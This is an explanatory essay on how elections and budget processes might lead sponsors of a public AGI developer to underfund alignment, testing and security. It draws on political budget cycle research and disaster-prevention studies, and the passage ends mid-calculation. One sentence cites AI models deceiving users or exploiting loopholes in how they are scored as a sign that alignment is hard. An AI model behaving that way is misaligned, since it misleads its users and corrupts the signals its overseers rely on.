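# Elections, budgets and safety spending at a public AGI developer

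## What is a public AGI developer, and how does politics reach it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do the whole range of human intellectual work, rather than one trade or one kind of problem. There is no agreed threshold. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) describes systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher standard. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) looks at effects instead, and writes of "transformative AI", meaning AGI capable enough to reshape the economy, the labour market and national security if fully deployed. A government that pays for a programme to acquire AGI must at some point declare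 that it has succeeded, and without an agreed threshold it will have some freedom to choose when.

Private companies build most of today's frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. A public AGI developer would be a body that builds frontier AI and that a government owns, charters or mainly funds. It would depend on its political sponsors (elected leaders, budget officials and legislators) for money and support. Much of the work that makes AGI less dangerous is expensive now, while its benefits come late and may never be visible. It is an open question whether sponsors who face elections would keep funding that work.

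### The forms on offer

The best-known proposal comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report each year on the security side of economic relations with China. In November 2024 all 12 members backed a report whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI. Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch multi-year contracting authority, with funding, to bring in leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would also give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that puts defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. Neither action concerns safety, and the recommendation does not mention testing. The request for multi-year authority suggests that the commissioners already saw year-by-year commitments as an obstacle to fast progress.

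In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes how such a project might work internally, without taking a position on whether anyone should start one. The government might not have to nationalise any company. Read literally, the Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of essential materials and compel firms to accept contracts, which could amount to a ban on large training runs outside the project. People disagree about whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

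Secrecy complicates the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the original project existed, as Bostrom points out, and Vice President Truman learned of it after Roosevelt's death. A project that secret would avoid most of the yearly budget argument and most outside scrutiny, unlike one that Congress openly debates and funds.

Proposals for a state corporation are less detailed. Kim's newspaper column *Why we need a TVA for AI* (November 2026) takes as its precedent the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned power company that grew out of a government dam. Kim reports that advocates want government involved in managing computing capacity, electricity and data infrastructure, along with AI models for nuclear fusion, codebreaking and defence. Some also want "golden shares", special stakes that would let a government veto a company's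 decisions when public safety is at risk. These proposals outline public control over what AGI runs on, but fall short of a plan for a state laboratory.

Bostrom's own proposal is closest to a chartered firm. "AGI Corp" would be a publicly traded American company, open to investors worldwide, with stronger internal oversight than large corporations usually have. Governments might subsidise it, waive rules for it and hold back its competitors. The US government could stop it from releasing unsafe products, or halt development until it met safety standards, but would promise not to seize the company. AGI Corp is therefore a borderline case of a public developer, because it would have official support but private owners, and its design is partly meant to limit politicians' influence.

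A public option is a government-run alternative that operates alongside private firms. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) call for publicly owned data centres and cloud services, publicly developed models, and a large staff of government AI experts. They also want rules like those legislators once wrote for railways and power companies. These would keep chip makers, cloud providers and model developers as separate businesses, require them to serve all customers on equal terms, and limit foreign ownership. The rules would change the market for private developers, but the developers would remain private.

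Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, objects that the government already has something like this. Contractors run the national supercomputing centres, as UT-Battelle does at Oak Ridge, and Lockwood thinks the centres work because of that partnership. The point is fair, and it means that a "public" developer need not be staffed by civil servants. A contractor-run laboratory that depends on federal money is about as exposed to its sponsors as an agency is.

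As of December 2026, no public AGI developer is publicly known to exist. Bostrom wrote in 2025 that, as far as outsiders could tell, no national government or international organisation was running a frontier AGI effort, and the arguments of late 2026 still assume this. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called for public ownership on 30 October. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had argued the opposite in June, on the ground that every technological revolution brings demands for central management. A commentary in Fortune (2026) listed government-led model development among several options for defence. The federal Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, relies on private firms. Several developers have pledged it $2.4 billion worth of computing, according to Townhall's *Don't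 Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

China is the harder case to classify. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that state policy and capital support the spread of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. State backing is less than state ownership or majority funding, but an outsider may struggle to tell them apart. Because there is no clear example of a public AGI developer to study, any judgement about one has to rely on how politics has affected other public bodies.

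### Safety work and its late results

Long-horizon safety investment is money, computing power or time that a developer gives up now to lower the risk of serious harm years later. The purest example is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their builders intend. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each line of alignment research, because nobody knows which lines, if any, will yield results. This is a sensible way to spread the risk, but it is awkward to defend at a budget hearing because most of the teams may produce nothing.

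Testing looks more routine. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams test and report on their models at fixed intervals (such as each quarter), whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability, and each time "effective compute" grows by a set factor. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. In the company policies that Hastings-Woodhouse compared in 2025, the factor was two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. Over a 64-fold increase, that means six rounds of tests under the first policy, three under the second and two under the third. So a developer can halve these rounds by changing one number in a policy document, without changing its budget for testing staff.

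Security mainly means preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, private firms may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing them. This is one of the better arguments for a public developer.

Computing power and delay are harder to find in financial accounts. Chips that run safety experiments could be training the next model instead, and a manager can reassign them in an afternoon without asking a legislature. How much a delay matters depends on how the sponsor values the lost months. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checkpoints at which a project would have to make a positive case that the next stage is safe before continuing. A sponsor who believes a rival is close behind may consider three months at a checkpoint a greater loss than the whole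 alignment budget.

The results of safety spending are hard to see within one presidential term. Suppose that a safety programme cuts the yearly chance of a grave accident from 2% to 1% (these figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones this precisely). Over a four-year term, the chance of avoiding an accident rises from about 92% to about 96%, so a president will most likely see no accident whether they fund the programme or cancel it. Most of the benefit comes in later presidents' terms. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one accident is about 33% without the programme and 18% with it.

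That example also depends on people knowing how the programme affects the risk, and in alignment they mostly don't. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's admission that building safe advanced AI might be anywhere from very easy to impossible, and suggests some signs to watch. The problem is probably hard if models keep deceiving their users or exploiting loopholes in how they are scored in training, and probably easier if remedies keep working as models grow. These signs help, but they can conflict, and the science of testing models is young. Developers also can't count on learning from disasters, as aircraft designers have, because losing control of a system more capable than its makers might be irreversible. Progress in capability is easier to judge, because a sponsor can watch a demonstration.

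### The American budget year

The US fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. Suppose a federal AGI agency wants $300 million (again an invented figure) for alignment research in fiscal year 2029, which begins on 1 October 2028.

1. The agency's request. In the spring of 2027 the alignment team makes its case inside the agency, against every other team. The agency's leaders settle on a single request and send it to the White House around September.
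2. The White House budget office. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) weighs the request against the president's priorities and sends back its decisions in late November. The agency can appeal. Once the president's budget goes to Congress, due in early February 2028, the agency's officials have to defend the president's figure, even if they asked for twice as much.
3. Authorization. An authorization law creates or renews a programme and may state how much Congress could later give it. For most programmes of this kind it provides no money.
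4. Appropriation. An appropriation is the law that lets an agency spend a stated sum, usually for one year. Both chambers must pass it and the president must sign it before 1 October 2028; if they miss the date, the agency lives on stopgap funding or shuts down.
5. The agency's own reallocation. Congress often appropriates money in broad accounts, so "alignment" may be one item among many inside a larger sum. Within limits, and often after telling the committees concerned, the agency can move money from one item to another. The team might receive $200 million in a year when Congress meant it to have $300 million.

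The whole budget process takes about eighteen months, so a team that asks for money in spring 2027 has to guess which tests it will need for models that nobody has built yet. In this case the fiscal year begins five weeks before a presidential election, so the new president will take office almost four months into a budget that someone else requested.

Real programmes have been at these intermediate steps, where a programme can have a name, a statute and a launch event but no money of its own. When Sitaraman and Pascal wrote in September 2024, the president's budget had included a request for $455 million for FASST, an Energy Department initiative to use its supercomputers, data and staff for AI, including work on AI safety. Congress had not yet appropriated the money, and they doubted that it would be enough. A 2023 bill for the National AI Research Resource, which was to give researchers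 access to computing power, made those resources "subject to the availability of appropriations".

Governments in parliamentary systems can plan further ahead. In its 2025 Spending Review, the British government set departments' day-to-day budgets through 2028–29 and their investment budgets through 2029–30. Parliament still votes on the money each year, but a government with a majority can usually count on winning that vote. A British safety laboratory could therefore hire staff for three years with some confidence. However, because the plan is a government decision, a new government can change it, as can the same government in a bad year.

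### Money, dates and people

Some people expect government control to make the developer plan further ahead. The essay *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* lists as an advantage of state control that governments are typically more patient than corporations. It offers no evidence for this, and it concedes that state control would probably intensify the race between countries. Lockwood, making a different point about contractors, remarks that companies last a lot longer than presidencies. Both may be right, since a state can outlive every firm in the industry while the people who direct its spending change every few years. Those people can influence the safety work through three main channels.

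Money is the most obvious way politics reaches a public AGI developer. At each step of the annual budget process, someone can cut the safety request to fund something more visible, and the last person who can do so works inside the agency. The developer's legal form affects how exposed it is to these cuts. The Tennessee Valley Authority funds itself by selling electricity, and AGI Corp would get its money from investors and customers, so neither would depend on a yearly appropriation.

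A sponsor can leave the safety budget intact and still put pressure on safety work by demanding results by a certain date. People may then shorten, skip or reinterpret safety work to meet it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission named no year for AGI, but a programme "dedicated to racing" has an implicit deadline, which is whenever the rival might get there. The Townhall column gives a more exact deadline, urging the president to point the Genesis Mission at curing cancer before the end of his term. The Constitution sets that date, which is unrelated to how long a cure would take to develop.

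Finally, politics reaches a public developer through its people and their mandates. A president chooses the heads of agencies and the boards of some state corporations, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority. New leaders can keep a safety team's budget while changing what the team is for. They can also revoke a mandate entirely. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies that trained the largest models to share their safety-test results with the government, and his successor revoked it in January 2025. Staff can also choose to leave. Sitaraman and Pascal hope to attract affordable experts who come for the mission, which Lockwood calls "patently absurd" at the salaries that AI companies pay. If Lockwood is right about pay, a public developer's safety researchers would stay mainly because they believed in the work, and a new administration that redefined the work could lose them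 without dismissing anyone.

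## Why might elected sponsors underfund safety?

Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied how elections affect public spending. Their theories are about inflation, taxes, debt and floods rather than AI. But the leaders in them must decide whether to pay now for something that mostly helps later, as a public AGI developer's sponsors would. Their decision depends on what voters can see, how long voters remember it and whom voters trust.

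### Voters with short memories

In *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle* (1989), Nordhaus restated his 1975 theory. He assumed that politicians want only to win the next election, and that voters judge them by the economy's recent performance, without trying to predict its future. A government can lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, some of which arrives later. It therefore fights inflation early in its term, when voters still have time to forget the hardship this causes, and stimulates the economy as the election approaches. Over many elections, the country drifts towards high inflation.

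A public AGI developer's equivalent of the pre-election boom would be an impressive new model, and its equivalent of the later inflation would be the risk it took on by hurrying. The strength of this effect depends on how short voters' memories are. *When Is Myopic Retrospection Rational?* (Achen, 2012) summarises decades of statistical work on economic voting, which found that only the most recent year or two seem to matter and that voters respond to changes in the economy rather than to its level. If they treat safety the same way, a programme that holds the chance of a grave accident at 1% every year gives them nothing to respond to.

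This argument's weak point is that it requires voters to be fooled repeatedly. If voters looked ahead and knew what politicians know, they would recognize a pre-election boom for what it is, and politicians would stop creating one. Rogoff and Sibert (1988), in *Elections and Macroeconomic Policy Cycles*, asked why voters should prefer a candidate who times taxes badly, or take the bad timing as a sign of good government to come. Nordhaus had some evidence that real voters are less discerning. In the 1970s, they seemed to react to inflation from oil and food shocks much as they did to inflation from excess demand at home. Even so, he expected any regular pattern to fade as voters learned about it.

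### Leaders who want to look competent

Rogoff and Sibert assume that voters are sensible but short of information. A competent government needs less revenue to provide the same services. Its leaders know how competent they are before voters do, and voters want to know because competence lasts for a while. Before an election, the government can set taxes low to appear competent, then cover the shortfall by printing money, which does more damage than higher taxes would have. Governments of middling competence do this most, and the least competent don't do it at all. The result is a political budget cycle, a regular change around elections in the size or make-up of public spending or, in this case, in how the government raises money.

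Rogoff (1987), in *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1990, extended the idea to what governments buy. This brings it closer to the question of safety. The government's budget in each period is:

visible spending + investment = taxes + the leader's competence

Voters see taxes and spending on visible services at once, but see investment only a period later, when it comes into use. In an invented example, every leader collects 100 in taxes, and competence adds 20 for a good leader and 10 for a poor one. If both spend 105 on visible services, the good leader has 15 left to invest and the poor one has 5. Cutting investment does more harm when there is less of it, so the poor leader loses more by matching the good leader's visible spending. A good leader can therefore prove their competence by raising visible spending and cutting taxes to the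 point where a poor leader would not copy them, even to win votes. The poor leader instead sets the best budget available.

In Rogoff's model, voters aren't fooled, but investment still falls before elections. Long-term safety spending fits the model's description of investment because it uses money that voters would otherwise see at work. The model therefore implies that the more able sponsor is the one who cuts it. Budgets in the model return to normal between elections, since voters soon learn how much the government invested. But voters might wait many years to learn whether alignment research did any good, so a sponsor could be tempted to cut it throughout the term.

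Rogoff argues that voters can learn from the pre-election budget which leaders are competent, and that this information may be worth the distortion in spending. He also shows that blocking only some of a leader's ways of signalling competence makes matters worse, because a competent leader turns to a more wasteful one. For example, a law that fixed the alignment team's budget would still let a sponsor press for the team's chips to be reassigned or for a shorter round of tests.

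The theory depends on voters having no easy way to check the government's work. Rogoff acknowledges that the cycle would disappear if a trusted group could monitor the government and tell everyone what it found. Neither the incumbent nor the challenger could be that monitor, since voters would have no reason to believe them. Rogoff also assumes, unrealistically, that the challenger is drawn at random from the population. In *Candidate Entry, Screening, and the Political Budget Cycle*, the economists Le Borgne and Lockwood (2000) argue that when candidates decide for themselves whether to run, those with low ability drop out before the campaign, which leaves less for a budget to reveal about ability (this Lockwood is not the critic of public AI).

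There is also evidence that higher spending can lose votes. *Conditional political budget cycles* (De Haan and Klomp, 2013) describes research by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that American voters punish politicians for letting public spending grow, whether taxes or borrowing pay for it. This would discourage a general increase in spending, but it wouldn't protect a safety programme, because a sponsor who wants to please voters without raising the total has to cut something else. *Pork Barrel Cycles* (Drazen and Eslava, 2006) models leaders who move money towards chosen groups at the expense of other voters or other spending. In the model, the voters who benefit can't tell whether the leader is courting them or really shares their priorities. A district that gets contracts from a data centre has a reason to defend its funding, but alignment research would help everyone slightly, so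 no particular district would defend it.

### Governments that expect to lose

A government may also spend differently because it expects to be replaced soon. In 1989 Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson argued that a conservative government might run a deficit if it expects a free-spending successor, because repaying the debt will leave that successor with less to spend. A year later Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini considered two parties that want to spend on different things, such as defence and welfare. The party in office chooses how to spend the borrowed money, but some of the repayment will come out of its rival's projects. The party in office therefore borrows too much, and borrows more when the parties disagree more or when it is more likely to lose.

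Safety investment is the reverse of borrowing, because today's government pays and a later one benefits. The sponsor may expect its successor to cancel the programme, which could waste much of the money. If the programme survives and prevents harm, the rival party will have more money to spend on things the sponsor doesn't want.

Both theories are about debt, though, and both need the parties to disagree. Nordhaus argues that they would, because parties that care about results as well as winning do not all settle on the policy the middle voter prefers. But it is less clear that they would disagree about safety. A catastrophic accident would be bad for supporters of both parties, and if both valued preventing one equally, the prospect of losing an election would matter much less.

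Persson and Svensson's logic can even lead to more safety spending. A safety-minded government that expects a careless successor has a reason to spend more now on things the successor can't undo. For example, it can pay for research and publish the results, though it can't guarantee that next year's tests will happen.

### Voters who distrust prevention

In the explanations so far, voters fail to reward prevention because they forget it or can't see it. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) reaches a bleaker result with fully rational voters. In its model, politicians have private information about their own motives. Voters are certain that incumbents spend less on disaster prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

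Voters may have good reason to punish a politician for spending more on prevention, even when they need it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) cites research in which voters expect the government to spend prevention money corruptly or inefficiently. A voter who can't observe a politician's motives may then take a request for a bigger prevention budget as a bad sign about the politician. Alignment research would be open to the same suspicion, because much of the money would go to a few specialised teams and computing suppliers, and very few voters could judge whether the work was any good.

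The argument depends on voters' distrust of government, which may not be enough by itself to turn them against spending on prevention. In national surveys, Gilens and colleagues found that most Americans, including people who distrust the government, supported more spending on disaster prevention. The surveys covered weather and disease, which people understand better than AI, so the result may not fully apply to AI safety.

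### How the sums come out for a sponsor

An example shows how much these assumptions matter. All of its figures are invented. A safety programme costs $100 million now and avoids $100 million of expected harm a year for ten years, so its benefits are ten times its cost. The sponsor has two years left in office and a 50% chance of four more. If the sponsor counts only the harm avoided while in office, the benefit is:

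2 × $100m + 0.5 × 4 × $100m = $400m

More than half of the programme's value is gone before voters form any opinion of it. Voters then credit the sponsor with a share, v, of the $400 million. The sponsor could have spent the $100 million on something that voters would credit in full, so the programme is worthwhile to the sponsor only if v × $400 million is at least $100 million, which requires v to be at least 0.25.

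| Sponsor's position | Benefit the sponsor counts | Smallest v at which the sponsor pays |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of re-election | $600m | 0.17 |
| 50% chance of re-election | $400m | 0.25 |
| No chance of re-election | $200m | 0.50 |
| 50% chance, but benefits start in year four | $150m | 0.67 |
| No chance, and benefits start in year four | $0 | Never pays |

In this example a three-year wait for results does more damage than certain defeat. That is bad news for alignment research.

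The theories differ mostly over v, the credit voters give a sponsor for safety spending. In Nordhaus's model, voters forget, so v is small for anything a government did early in its term. In Rogoff's, voters can't see investment before they vote, so v is close to zero at the election. In Gailmard and Patty's, extra spending on prevention loses votes, so v is effectively negative, and a sponsor who cared only about credit wouldn't pay for it.

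Rogoff would also dispute the table's row for a sponsor with no chance of re-election, in which losing the chance of another term doubles the credit that the sponsor needs. In Rogoff's model, leaders with no election ahead have nobody to impress, so they set the best budget they can. The results differ because Rogoff's leader enjoys office but also shares in the country's welfare as a citizen, whereas the sponsor in the example cares only about credit. A president in a final term could therefore be the safety team's best or worst sponsor, depending on how much they care about the country's welfare compared with credit.

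### Why sponsors might pay anyway

Politicians want credit, but they also fear blame, which the example leaves out. *To Act or not to Act?* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020) models an incumbent who can pay to prevent a disaster that might be coming. An incumbent who does nothing loses the election if the disaster strikes, while one who acts loses only if voters learn there was no threat.

Call the probability of the threat p, and call y the probability that, after the incumbent acts, nobody learns whether the threat was real. Doing nothing carries a p chance of defeat. Acting carries a (1 − p)(1 − y) chance, since the threat has to be false and voters have to discover it. Acting is therefore safer for the incumbent whenever:

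p > (1 − y) / (2 − y)

If the truth always comes out, the incumbent acts only when disaster is more likely than not. If it comes out half the time, the incumbent acts when the probability of disaster is above one in three. If it never comes out, the incumbent acts on any risk, however small. So when voters can't see what prevention achieved, they find it hard to reward but also hard to condemn as a waste. The earlier invented figure of a 2% yearly chance of a grave accident comes to about 8% over a four-year term. At that risk, the incumbent would pay for prevention if the chance of the truth staying hidden were above roughly 91%. That is plausible for AI safety, because it would be very hard to prove that an accident that never happened could not have happened.

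Fear of being blamed for a disaster is the best argument against expecting elected sponsors to neglect safety, but it only applies to disasters that would happen while they are in office. Blame for an accident in ten years' time would fall on whoever held office then. Blame is also easy to avoid. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) describes several studies which find that voters reward incumbents for visible leadership in a crisis and for securing relief money, so a leader who handles a disaster well can benefit from it. It also notes that sharing disaster response between levels of government complicates accountability. A public AGI developer's safety budget would pass through the agency, the White House and Congress, and each could blame the others.

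The result above holds when voters judge only how the decision turned out. Fishman and Klunover find that if voters also use the decision to judge the leader's competence, leaders stop using their private information. An uninformed leader can only go by the average risk, and so always makes the same choice. Voters who see that choice suspect ignorance, and informed and uninformed leaders end up adopting the same policy, either always acting or never acting. A sponsor who has read an alarming briefing from the developer's safety team might then behave exactly like one who has not.

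Parties also outlast their leaders. If the sponsor's party will hold office for the next two years and then has an even chance of holding it in each of the following eight, it counts $600 million of the benefit in the example, so v need only be about 0.17. A party that expects to face voters repeatedly may also restrain its leaders to protect its reputation. Rogoff accepts that this could nearly remove the budget cycle if leaders are patient, luck plays a small part in elections and elections are close together. He doubts that this happens often, because elections are usually years apart and luck probably matters a good deal.

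Finally, politicians may care about the public good. Rogoff and Sibert had to assume that politicians care at least a little, because a government that cared only about winning would accept any amount of damage for a tiny gain in votes. Even a little concern may be enough to get safety funded. In the example, a sponsor who gives the full $1 billion benefit a tenth of the weight given to the cost will pay even if voters give no credit for it.

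There is some evidence that politicians will support protective policies even when doing so may hurt them electorally. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini studied federal disaster declarations from 1989 to 2014 in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies, and Electoral Accountability*. Members of Congress whose districts had suffered a hurricane were more likely to support environmental regulation in the following year. The change lasted, and they did worse at the next election. However, they changed after a disaster, which may be too late with AGI. A well-meaning sponsor would also have to believe the estimate that the programme would avoid $1 billion of harm. A sponsor who thought it would avoid $100 million in total would have to care about the public's gain as much as the cost.

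A sponsor might also misjudge the voters. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about disaster relief than prevention. Officials who believe this may not publicise their prevention work, so voters hear little about it and have little chance to reward it. That could be why Healy and Malhotra found electoral rewards for relief spending but none for preparedness. The sponsor sets the safety budget according to its guess at v, which can stay too low for years without any election correcting it.

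## Do elections in fact shift public money away from prevention?

Elections usually change public budgets only a little, and economists still disagree about whether they reduce investment. The closest evidence on prevention comes from American disaster policy, where voters rewarded presidents for relief payments but gave them no measurable credit for preparedness.

### How big political budget cycles are

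*Seeing the forest through the trees* (Philips, 2016) pooled 1,198 estimates from 88 studies published between 2000 and 2015. The studies used different countries, periods and measures, so Philips converted each result into a partial correlation. This shows how closely two things move together after allowing for other influences, on a scale from −1 to 1. Around elections, public spending rose (an average correlation of about 0.05), revenue fell (about −0.05) and the budget balance worsened (about −0.11). By a common rule of thumb, a correlation below 0.10 is small. Squaring these figures shows that elections account for about 0.25% of the variation in spending that other factors leave unexplained, and about 1.2% of that in the balance.

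*Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27* (Afonso, Alves and Leal, 2026) uses quarterly figures for the 27 EU countries from 2000 to 2024. In the year up to an election, primary spending, which is everything except interest on debt, grew by about 0.49 percentage points of GDP more than at other times. Primary spending in these countries is about 43% of GDP, so the extra growth is just over 1% of that spending. In a country with a €1 trillion economy, it is about €4.9 billion.

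*Election-Induced Fiscal Policy Cycles in Emerging Market and Developing Economies* (de Haan, Ohnsorge and Yu, 2023) finds a similar rise in poorer countries, of 0.5 percentage points of GDP across 104 countries between 1993 and 2022. Primary spending in these countries averages 23% of GDP, so the same rise is about twice as large relative to the budget as in richer countries.

Published estimates may be too high because of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favour results that show an effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty) is above about 2. The partial correlation r depends on the t-statistic and on the degrees of freedom, df, which is roughly the number of observations:

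r = t / √(t² + df)

A t-statistic of 2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.05 with 1,600 degrees of freedom, but 0.20 with only 100. If the true correlation is 0.03 and researchers don't publish results with a t-statistic below 2, every published small study will exaggerate the effect several times over.

Cazals and Mandon (2016), in *Political Budget Cycles*, a working paper, looked for signs of this in 1,331 estimates from 57 cross-country studies. They plotted each estimate against its precision. Without bias, such a plot looks like an upside-down funnel, with the precise estimates close together at the top and the imprecise ones scattered evenly on both sides below. Theirs leaned towards larger cycles, and the t-statistics bunched around 2. They then fitted a simple equation:

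reported effect = genuine effect + b × standard error

If there were no bias, b would be about zero, because an effect shouldn't get larger when someone measures it less precisely. Cazals and Mandon estimated b at between 0.64 and 0.92, and the genuine effect at between 0.021 and 0.033. At a standard error of 0.05, about the average in Philips's collection, the bias adds between 0.03 and 0.05 to the reported effect, making it at least twice the genuine one. Philips also found publication bias, and in both analyses a small cycle remained after correcting for it. The two analyses draw on much of the same literature, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears.

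Reported cycles have also shrunk. The average estimate in Cazals and Mandon's collection more than halved between 1992 and 2014. After they corrected for bias, the effect in the newest papers was a quarter or a fifth of that in the oldest. Governments may have become more restrained, or researchers more careful. The trend isn't smooth, though, because papers from 2001 to 2005 showed no genuine cycle.

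### Which spending moves

Rogoff's theory implies that leaders cut investment before an election, because voters won't see the investment's results in time. A rival theory predicts that they invest more, since they can build roads where they need votes. Economists often test these ideas by comparing capital spending (on assets such as roads and buildings) with current spending (on running costs such as salaries and subsidies).

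Each theory has studies in its favour. When Philips pooled them, there was no clear change in capital spending, current spending, or spending on education and health, which many people would expect a government to raise before a vote. The largest increase was in grants between levels of government, at more than twice the effect for total spending. Total spending rose more clearly than most of its parts, and Philips suggests that leaders may add a little to several budgets at once.

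Cazals and Mandon, however, found a clear shift from capital to current spending. Their result may differ from Philips's because they kept only comparisons between countries, whereas more than a third of the estimates Philips collected concern municipal or state elections. There is evidence from Colombian towns and Indian states that capital spending rises before local elections. A mayor can open a new road near the voters, while a national government may find it quicker to raise pay or benefits.

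The European results don't fit this explanation well, because they are for national elections and investment rose too. The estimates from Afonso and colleagues are:

| Type of spending | Usual level (% of GDP) | Extra growth before an election (points of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers, subsidies and other primary spending | 22.2 | 0.29 |
| Investment | 3.8 | 0.09 |
| Public employees' pay | 11.0 | 0.08 |
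| Goods and services for day-to-day use | 6.1 | 0.03 |

Investment makes up about 9% of primary spending but received about 19% of the increase. It began to speed up at least eighteen months before the vote, which suggests that governments schedule projects to finish at a politically useful time. But the evidence for this rise is weak. The rise is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, and it disappears when Afonso and colleagues compare each quarter with the previous one instead of with the same quarter a year earlier.

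De Haan and colleagues found that governments in developing countries cut public investment after elections, with no significant change beforehand. In the twelve months after the vote, governments reversed most of the rise in primary spending. About half of that reversal came from cuts to public investment, while the pay rises stayed in place. A study that looked only at the months before the vote would have missed these cuts. If a public AGI developer's sponsors behaved the same way, its safety work might be in more danger in the year after an election, when the government needs savings that few people will notice.

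Even a firm result on capital spending would be weak evidence about whether elections hurt safety work, though, because capital spending is a poor proxy for prevention. Much of a safety team's budget would go on salaries, which these studies generally count as current spending, the kind Cazals and Mandon found leaders favouring. Rogoff's argument is about what voters can see before they vote, whereas the split between capital and current spending depends on whether the money buys a lasting asset. Voters can see a capital project such as a new bridge, but they can't see a round of model tests, which is a running cost.

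### What makes cycles weaker

Fiscal rules (legal limits on deficits, debt or spending) are among the best-supported restraints on how elections affect budgets. De Haan and colleagues used an International Monetary Fund (IMF) index that scores rules higher when they have a stronger legal basis, cover more of the government and come with formal enforcement. Elections affected budgets only in countries that scored below about 1.5. Being in an IMF lending programme had a similar but weaker restraining effect. In the European figures, an election added 1.47 points of GDP to the growth in primary spending in countries outside the EU at the time, compared with 0.40 points once they had joined and come under its limits on deficits and debt. Joining the EU also changes much else, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

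Budget cycles also seem to be weaker where voters are well informed. De Haan and colleagues cite Veiga and colleagues, who found in 2017 that cycles are weaker where the media are freer. To measure how informed voters are, De Haan and colleagues multiply media freedom by secondary schooling, reasoning that people need both reliable news and the education to interpret it. Elections had no clear effect on the deficit in countries with more informed voters. Because the measure combines media freedom and schooling, it can't show the effect of a free press by itself.

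Evidence is mixed on whether budget cycles weaken as democracies gain experience. Cazals and Mandon found that the average cycle came mainly from young democracies and nearly disappeared in established ones. De Haan and colleagues compared cycles in each new democracy's first four elections with those in its later elections and found no difference. They also found similar cycles in democracies and non-democracies, even though autocrats have little risk of losing.

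Afonso and colleagues report two further restraints, both with weak statistical support. Elections added about 0.10 points of GDP to spending growth in countries with debts above 90% of GDP, compared with 0.58 elsewhere. They added 0.38 points under coalition governments and 0.90 under other governments. One possible reason is that coalition partners watch each other, since extra spending may help one party more than the rest.

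They also found a rise only before scheduled elections. A government facing an early election has little time to change a budget that is already law. American federal elections have fixed dates, so a president always has time to prepare. But Cazals and Mandon found that studies restricted to scheduled elections tend to report smaller cycles, so fixed dates may not make much difference.

If Cazals and Mandon are right, the United States should have weak election cycles in total spending because it is an old democracy with a free press. That might not protect a safety budget, because they also suggest that leaders who can't raise total spending without angering voters move money between programmes instead. A rule that held total spending steady could therefore leave the least visible programmes more exposed to cuts.

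### Relief and preparedness in American counties

Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied prevention directly in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They matched federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness with disaster damage and presidential votes in counties across the United States (except Alaska) for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants to families with damaged homes. Preparedness included flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning. For each election, they added up the previous three years' spending in each county.

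The statistical model compares each county with itself over time, so a county that is always prone to floods, or always Republican, doesn't distort the result. It also controls for national swings, recent damage and the previous vote share of the president's party in the county.

Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per resident increased the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points. Healy and Malhotra calculate that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly below zero and not statistically distinguishable from it. Even at the upper end of the 95% range, the same increase in preparedness spending would have gained the president's party only about 0.1 points.

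The study is observational, and counties received 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party in the previous election. The model controls for that earlier vote, and the result held up under several other checks, but presidents may still have sent money to places where their support was already growing.

Healy and Malhotra also tested why voters ignored preparedness. Projects that began and ended within a single presidential term earned no votes, which suggests that the reason was not a later president getting the credit. The largest projects earned no votes either. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, but not when it was collective, such as clearing debris. Voters may therefore have been responding to a personal payment rather than to disaster help as such. Very little preparedness money went to individuals, so these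 data can't show whether voters would have rewarded it in that form.

That is discouraging for AI safety. In the earlier invented example, a sponsor was reluctant largely because they had to wait for results. But if voters mainly reward personal payments, a safety programme would earn little credit even if it produced results within a year, because everyone would share its benefits.

### How a dollar of preparedness saves $15

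The same study estimates what voters were giving up when they ignored preparedness. Healy and Malhotra compared damage in each county with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles, then worked out the value of a dollar:

1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%.
2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so that increase avoided about $49.4 million of damage.
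3. Two cycles of preparedness spending came to about $670 million, so the 1% increase cost $6.7 million.
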